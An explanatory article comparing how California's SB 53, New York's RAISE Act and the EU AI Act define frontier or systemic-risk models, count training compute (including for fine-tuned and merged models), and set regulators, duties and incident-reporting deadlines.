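# How frontier AI disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU differ in thresholds, definitions and deadlines

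## What are the California, New York and EU rules, and how did they come about?

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models to explain how they manage severe risks and to report dangerous incidents to the authorities. California enacted the first such American law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and replaced its text three months later. The European Union had already included comparable duties in its AI Act, a much broader law that entered into force in August 2024. The same few companies are subject to all three laws. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, are based in California and have customers in New York and Europe, so they will answer to several authorities for the same models once New York's duties begin in January 2027.

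### Frontier models and FLOP

The state laws use the term *foundation model* for an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples, as are many small models that are not considered dangerous. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's nearest equivalent is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model. EU law presumes that a model has this status if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

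Those operations are the arithmetic done to train a model. A model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, software feeds the model text or images, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to make the errors smaller, repeating this an enormous number of times. Every adjustment takes multiplications and additions. One such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. (FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about three thousand years to reach 10^26, so developers train on many thousands of chips at once.

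Legislators use compute as a stand-in for what they care about, which is what a model can do. Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Earlier drafters also tried other measures. The definition in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* covers, included a minimum of tens of billions of parameters, roughly the number of weights. California's legislators knew that their threshold might become outdated. In SB 53's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk too and may call for further legislation.

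### Why disclosure and not licensing

None of the three regimes is a licensing law, which would require a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. California came close to a much more demanding law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that bill would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, have safety protocols in place before training began and pay for independent audits every year. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

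Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for an approach based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He then convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on a replacement. Three of the experts, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, later summed up their report's principles as transparency and "trust but verify" in a statement published in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

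One argument for requiring disclosure instead of licences is that regulators know too little to decide which models are safe. A licensing agency would have to make that decision, and there is no settled test for it. Disclosure rules are easier for an agency to run and produce some of the missing evidence. They are also easier for companies to follow, since the large developers were already publishing documents about how they handle severe risks. California's legislators noted this in their findings, but complained that not all developers gave consistent or sufficient information. SB 53 made the voluntary practice mandatory, and the legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

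Publishing a plan does not make a model safe. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large frontier developer (in the state laws, one above a revenue threshold) to follow the plan it publishes, and the state can sue if it does not. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, so a company that promises little in its plan has few commitments the state can enforce.

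*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil society groups and a number of researchers raised a related concern with EU leaders, writing that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including claims about compute.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. The governor's office presented it as a model for other states and as filling a gap left by the federal government, which had passed no comprehensive AI law.

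The law imposes three main duties. Large frontier developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a *transparency report* by the time they release a new frontier model, and the large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments. All frontier developers must report *critical safety incidents*, which include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

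Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Developers file them through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology. Cal OES reviews the reports but cannot fine anyone; only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty in court. Each year, the Department of Technology reviews whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" still fit the technology. It can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier draft of the law would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly, but legislators removed that power.

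### New York's RAISE Act, and its second text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, in a form quite different from the current one. That version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on the computing power to train frontier models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). It also went beyond disclosure and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were ten times what they are now.

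Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes. The changes were made through a chapter amendment, a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that legislators will then pass an agreed revision. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment repeals the first text and replaces it with a new article, so the release ban and $100 million test discussed in 2025 commentary are no longer in the law.

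Legislators took most of the new article from California. The definitions of foundation model, frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match SB 53 almost word for word. So do the ten topics that a framework must cover and the contents of a transparency report. The gaps that remain are few enough to list:

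- New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California gives them 15 days.
- In New York, large frontier developers must file a statement that names their main owners, and must pay a share of what it costs the state to run the law.
- New York's regulator can write rules, including new reporting requirements. No California agency has a comparable power.
- California protects whistleblowers in SB 53. The RAISE Act has no such provision.
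- New York's maximum fine rises after a first violation, and California's stays the same.
- The RAISE Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.
- California bars its cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York's text is silent on this.

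The California and New York laws also have smaller differences in phrasing. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that the territorial limit could help New York's law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits how far one state may burden trade with the others. Such a challenge is plausible because a White House executive order created a task force in late 2025 to litigate against state AI laws.

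New York's regulator is DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. As in California, the Attorney General brings the main enforcement cases, but DIGIT can itself fine a company that fails to file its ownership statement or files a false one.

### The EU's three layers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Its draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added one, Chapter V, during negotiations that ended in a political deal in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The chapter binds *providers*, the companies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market.

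Chapter V has two tiers of obligations. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, though some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Providers of systemic-risk models must go beyond disclosure and also assess and reduce the risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and loss of human control among those risks. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). No American state took comparable powers over a model's release.

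Much of what people call "the EU rules" is not in the Act, and the legal force of the texts differs.

The Act is binding law in every member state, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on key concepts, such as who counts as the provider of a modified model. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but they set out how the Commission interprets the law it enforces, so a provider that departs from them should expect to have to defend its own interpretation.

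The Code of Practice, from the same month, is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Providers can also demonstrate compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Their duties under the Act are the same whether or not they sign the Code.

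Several of the EU's most precise requirements, including its shortest deadlines for reporting incidents, come from the Code. Meeting those deadlines is one accepted way to comply with a looser obligation in the Act, whereas statute sets New York's 72-hour deadline.

### Who has signed the Code

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. Among them were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The membership moves: in April the European Commission had listed 28, and eight names have since gone while one has arrived. All six of those larger companies were on both lists. (The "more than 180" signatories in some news reports appear to belong to a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

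Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI objected that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025), which also reported an expectation that signatories would face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. In September 2026, Meta was still not on the list of signatories, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

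### Illinois

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI disclosure law when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely follows the California and New York template, but it adds a yearly independent audit that neither state requires. The law firm argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their frontier models nationwide.

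| Regime | Regulator | Enforcer | Kinds of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Cal OES | Attorney General | Public framework and transparency reports; incident reports; confidential summaries of risk from internal use; whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT | Attorney General; DIGIT for ownership statements | Same as California without whistleblower protection; ownership statement and fees |
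| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Attorney General | Public framework and transparency reports; incident reports; ownership statement and fees; whistleblower protection; independent audits |
| EU AI Act, Chapter V | AI Office | European Commission | All general-purpose models: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic-risk models: also risk assessment and reduction, security, incident reports |

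## Which models pass 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP?

By mid-2025, about 30 publicly known models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and perhaps two had passed the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California and New York use. More have passed both since. Exact counts are hard to get because most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### What each law says about compute

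The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* has the same wording. A foundation model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations is therefore a frontier model and one trained with 9×10^25 is not, regardless of how well either performs or how dangerous it turns out to be.

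In the EU, passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

The states also count integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), but the EU text mentions only floating-point ones. This difference has had little effect so far because models are normally trained with floating-point numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the 16-bit floating-point format as the industry standard for training.

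The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to identify which models are general-purpose. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than that and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech exceeds the figure but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job.

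### Estimating compute from a model's design

Before training a language model, a developer decides how many parameters it will have and how much text to train it on. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For many large models, the Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

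| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2×10^24 | Neither |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6×10^25 | EU only |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2×10^26 | EU and states |

The formula is crude but works well. Erben and colleagues applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and got 3.8×10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation that accounted for the length of the training texts gave 4.06×10^25. Both results are well above the EU threshold of 10^25 and well below the states' threshold of 10^26.

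Total parameter count is a poor guide to which laws apply to a model with a "mixture-of-experts" design. Such a model uses only some of its parameters on any one token, and only those active parameters go into the formula. If the trillion-parameter model in the table used 100 billion parameters per token, its training would take 1.2×10^25 operations instead of 1.2×10^26, and the state laws would no longer cover it.

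### Estimating compute from the chips

The guidelines' other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%.

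xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in July 2024. The Commission's guidelines assume a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for each chip, so a cluster of that size would perform about 4×10^19 operations a second at 40% utilisation. It would pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day of training and 10^26 after about 29 days. A 90-day run would use 3.1×10^26 FLOP, with a range of 1.5×10^26 to 4.6×10^26 across typical utilisation rates.

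The peak speed depends on how precisely the chips store numbers. Chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and every operation counts equally under the guidelines, whatever its precision. A developer that switched to 8-bit training could therefore reach either threshold in about half the time.

### How exact the figure has to be

Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. They recommended that the EU require both estimates and combine them.

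The European Commission's guidelines let providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A provider could therefore report 8.5×10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that is really over the 10^25 threshold. The definitions in the California and New York laws set no method and no margin of error.

The regimes also differ in which compute they count. The European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by an AI model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers can leave out compute used for safety testing and for experiments that contribute only to researchers'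 knowledge. The state definitions include the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning, but do not mention synthetic data. The same model might therefore have a higher total under the EU rules than under California's.

### The models between the two thresholds

In mid-2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI training, listed 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Most of those with a numerical estimate fall between the EU and state thresholds. The table gives some examples, with Epoch AI's confidence rating for each.

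| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Confidence | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 2.1×10^25 | Low | EU only |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8×10^25 | High | EU only |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8×10^25 | Low | EU only |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0×10^25 | Low | EU only |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative | EU, probably states |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | High | EU and states |

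Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco also fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Developers that offer these models in Europe may have to meet the EU's strictest requirements for general-purpose models, but the models are not frontier models under California or New York law. Inflection-2's developer reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP. The EU threshold is "greater than" 10^25, so the rounded figure doesn't show whether Inflection-2 passes it.

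The law does not always cover a model above the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example. They were also unsure whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora would count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, indicate that these generators generally do.

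The largest training runs have grown since that list. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, and finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, estimates 1.3×10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. That would be 13 times the states' threshold and 130 times the EU's. This is one writer's estimate, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

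The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP now looks low compared with what a single company can train. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. With one million, a laboratory could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train, so each of those models would exceed the EU threshold.

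### Forecasts

Researchers made several forecasts in the first half of 2025, mostly by extending past growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. ("Notable" models include those that are state of the art, widely used or highly cited.) The 2027 figure could range from 10 to 80, depending on the pace of investment. The projection counts only new training runs, so several products built on one base model count once.

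Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Erben and colleagues forecast only the EU threshold, and only to August 2026, but their range was 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide for a regulator to plan staffing around. Together, the forecasts suggest that both thresholds will cover many more models each year if they stay unchanged.

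### Estimating without published figures

Few of these estimates rest on a figure the developer published. Epoch AI uses the formula above when a company discloses a model's size and training data. When the company discloses neither, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests, assuming that better scores generally take more compute.

The institute checked this method on models whose training compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5×10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The institute thought another 22 models were probably under 10^25 but could not rule out that they were over it.

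Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, the institute estimated that training used between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP, a range that covers almost the entire gap between the EU and state thresholds. The institute gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3. These "reasoning" models do a lot of extra computation when they answer, so their test scores are an even weaker guide to how much computation went into training them.

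Developers know their own figures much better than this, so the uncertainty mostly affects everyone else. The state laws do little to reduce it, since they don't require transparency reports to include training compute. In the EU, a provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission, give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it. The AI Office will therefore have better numbers than the public or American regulators, though the numbers still come from the company. Erben and colleagues suggest checking them against cloud computing companies' records, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU has little power to demand such records.

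### Is compute a good proxy?

Critics say compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the link is increasingly unpredictable and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues answer her objections one by one.

One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Suppose these gains halved the compute needed for a given capability every year. Two years after a model that took 2×10^26 operations, an equally capable one would take only 5×10^25, and the state laws would cover only the first. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Erben and colleagues cite its V3 and R1 models as evidence of the trend, and none of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list is DeepSeek's.

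Small models have also improved with very little extra training. On GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, scoring 80% used to require a model with about 34 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues describe a model with only 1.3 billion parameters whose score rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that added about 2% to its original training compute. This evidence is limited because it concerns a single kind of task. They also note that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones when reasoning across different subjects.

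The computation a model does when it answers a question is a more difficult problem for the laws. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length, or produce several answers and pick the best, and they do better with more computing power. This computation is not training, so it does not count toward any of the thresholds. Two companies could run the same model and get quite different abilities from it, depending on how much computation they used for each answer.

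A very large training run can also produce a disappointing model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. According to the same article, the big companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods. The Commission's guidelines exclude most such experiments from the compute count.

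Defenders of compute mostly accept these points but reply that the alternatives are worse. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy", but considers it the most suitable measure at present. Developers can calculate it easily, and Erben and colleagues think that they typically know whether a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run. They can't get test scores until they have a model to test. Training costs also rise with compute, so a compute threshold tends to exclude small companies.

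Evidence also links training compute to capability. Among 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. Compute also gives some idea of a model's average performance across many tasks, although it is a poor guide to performance on any particular one. Developers have so far tended to use efficiency gains to build bigger models instead of spending less.

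Compute seems a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but a weak measure of how dangerous they are. The EU uses it roughly as a first filter, since the Commission can add a capable model below the threshold and exempt a harmless one above it. California and New York have no such flexibility, so their duties for frontier models would not apply to a dangerous model trained with 5×10^25 operations unless legislators changed the definition. However, their higher threshold excludes many older models that the EU's threshold covers even though they are no longer close to the frontier.

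### Changing the EU threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It can also add other tests, such as benchmark scores. The Commission says it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make this necessary.

In April 2026, the EU's public guidance still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26, which would match California and New York, because they thought the current figure would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and suggested reviewing it twice a year.

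One argument for lowering the threshold is that training is becoming more efficient, so a given capability takes less compute each year. But the number of models is growing and the AI Office can examine only so many, which is a reason to raise it. A lower threshold would also cover many old models.

A threshold could also adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning looked at a rule that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. In their forecast, this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would now be about 5×10^25 FLOP. If the estimate of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 is right, the threshold would rise to 1.3×10^26, above the states' 10^26. However, a company planning a model could not be sure where the threshold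 would be by the time the model was finished. A leading laboratory could also affect its rivals' obligations by choosing when to disclose a large run.

The Commission could also consider factors other than compute. One of the EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, says thresholds could take into account how many users a model may affect. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure this. It argues that some harms, such as those from a biased model, depend more on how many people use the model than on how advanced it is.

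### Changing the state threshold

The California Department of Technology must make the first of its yearly recommendations by January 1, 2027. The department says it stopped taking public comments at the start of June 2026. In August, the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still showed no filing.

SB 53 requires the department to consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and to align with a federal definition where that fits the purposes of the act. The department must also consult academics, companies and the open-source community. It should aim for definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify.

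Compute does well on the first two of those aims, since a developer can calculate it before training with a one-line formula. It does badly on the third as long as companies keep their figures private. To address this, the department could recommend that developers publish their training compute, which would also make it easier to judge whether the threshold is set at the right level.

A change to California's threshold would not automatically change New York's, because New York's law contains its own copy of the definition. That copy still set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in November 2026. If only California changed its threshold, a model could be a frontier model in one state but not in the other.

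## How is compute counted when a model is fine-tuned or built on another?

Companies often build on a model that someone else has already trained, such as an open model whose weights they can download. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data, for example medical records or computer code, which usually costs much less than training a new model from scratch. In *reinforcement learning*, another common method, the model attempts many tasks and software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods add to the total number of operations used to train the model, and sometimes two or more companies have contributed to that total.

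In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. California and New York have no such rule, and their definitions leave it unclear whether a company has to count compute that someone else used.

### The state definitions

California's SB 53 defines the model and the developer separately. A frontier model's compute total includes the original training run and later changes to the model. The law names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and adds "other material modifications" that the developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". New York copied this definition.

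When one company does all the training, counting compute is a simple matter of addition. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^26. If it later uses another 2×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

A frontier developer is a person (including a company) who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, provided "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the threshold. Lawyers could read this in two ways when one company modifies another's model.

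On the inherited-compute reading, a company that modifies a model counts all the compute used to train it, including the original developer's training run. The condition about computing power refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which expressly includes the original run. That definition doesn't require the same company to have trained the "preceding" model. This reading also prevents two companies from both staying below the threshold by splitting the training of a very large model.

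On the own-compute reading, the modifier counts only the operations it used itself. This fits the words "the person has used" better, because a company that downloads a finished model did not use the computing power that produced it. Courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. If modifiers also had to count the original compute, those words would add almost nothing, because practically anyone who trained a frontier model would meet the condition. The own-compute reading also fits the legislators' stated aim of sparing smaller companies.

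Under the inherited-compute reading, a hobbyist who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model trained with 2×10^26 operations might become a frontier developer, with a duty to report critical safety incidents. The word "material" may exclude trivial changes, but SB 53 doesn't define it, and the phrase "*other* material modifications" suggests that legislators regarded all fine-tuning as material.

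Counting only a company's own compute seems to fit the law's text and purpose better, though it leaves the loophole open. A cautious company would still add the original developer's compute to its own before concluding that the law does not apply. The California Department of Technology could recommend clearer wording in its yearly review of the definitions.

### What the EU counts

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines sets out which uses of compute providers should count and which they can leave out.

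| Use of compute | Counts toward the 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|
| Initial training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
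| Training a separate model to score outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
| Testing the model for dangerous capabilities | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Merging means combining the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them. If a developer merges two models that were trained separately with 6×10^24 operations each, the merged model's total is 1.2×10^25, which passes the EU threshold even though neither original did.

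Compute from an abandoned training run counts if the developer starts the next run from the abandoned run's weights, but not if the developer only learned from it how to train the next model. Compute used in failed experiments to generate synthetic data does not count.

This full count applies to systemic-risk models and to checking whether a model is one. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the weights. A company checking a small model against the 10^23 FLOP figure can therefore leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

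### Later training by the original provider

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large initial training run. It counts anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as development of the same model. This includes fine-tuning for a specialised purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines.

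According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the April 2025 draft separated "distinct models", which each needed their own documentation and risk assessment, from "new versions", for which a provider could update existing documents. Under the final version, a provider never creates a new model by continuing to train an old one, but it must keep the model's documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks.

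The provider also has to keep counting. If it trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and later adds 3×10^24 of reinforcement learning, the total passes 10^25. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. On this point the EU and the states largely agree, since both add a developer's later training to its earlier training. (When a modified model needs a new transparency report under the state laws is a separate matter.)

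### When a modifier becomes an EU provider

The Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test in its guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, but the Commission still judges each case individually.

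The test is relative because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data rises with the number of parameters. Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on a million documents takes about 100 times as much compute as fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on the same documents, so a fixed limit would catch modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. The Commission expects that a company using more than a third of the original compute will also have used a lot of new data and changed the risks in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee.

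Most businesses that adapt a model will stay far below that threshold. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives the example of a company that puts a modestly fine-tuned model into a customer chatbot under its own brand. The company has duties as the provider of an AI *system* (the finished product), but the original developer remains the provider of the model. CMS advises such companies to document why their changes fall below the threshold.

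Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them its weights. It can then be unclear whether the customer or the original provider modified the model. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes that the modified model is one too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties to assess and reduce risk. The guidelines don't expressly limit those heavier duties to the modification.

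If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold. This is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3×10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models (a third of 10^23).

The substitute is usually much stricter than the normal test. For a model trained with 4×10^26 operations, the normal one-third threshold is 1.3×10^26, 40 times the substitute figure. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask the original provider how much compute it used, or to estimate it.

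### Three worked cases

In each of these cases, one company modifies a model that an unrelated company trained.

| Original model | Added by modifier | States, inherited compute | States, own compute | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^26 | 5×10^25 | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer | Not a provider |
| 2×10^25 | 9×10^25 | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
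| Systemic-risk model of unknown size | 4×10^24 | Depends on the original's size | Not a frontier developer | Provider of a systemic-risk model |

Adding 5×10^25 operations to a model trained with 4×10^26 brings the total to 4.5×10^26, so the modified model is clearly a frontier model under the state laws. The modifier is a frontier developer only if the original compute counts toward its total, because its own contribution is half the threshold. In the EU, the modification is 12.5% of the original compute, so the modifier is not a provider under the indicative test. If the modifier could not estimate the original compute, the substitute threshold of 3.3×10^24 would apply, and the same modification would make it a provider.

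Suppose one company trains a model with 2×10^25 operations and another modifies it using 9×10^25 more. Under the state laws, the total of 1.1×10^26 makes the result a frontier model. On the own-compute reading, however, neither company used more than 10^26 operations, so the model would have no frontier developer and nobody would have to publish a transparency report for it. If one company had done all the training, it would be a frontier developer on either reading. The EU result is clear because the modifier used 4.5 times the original compute on a model that was already above 10^25.

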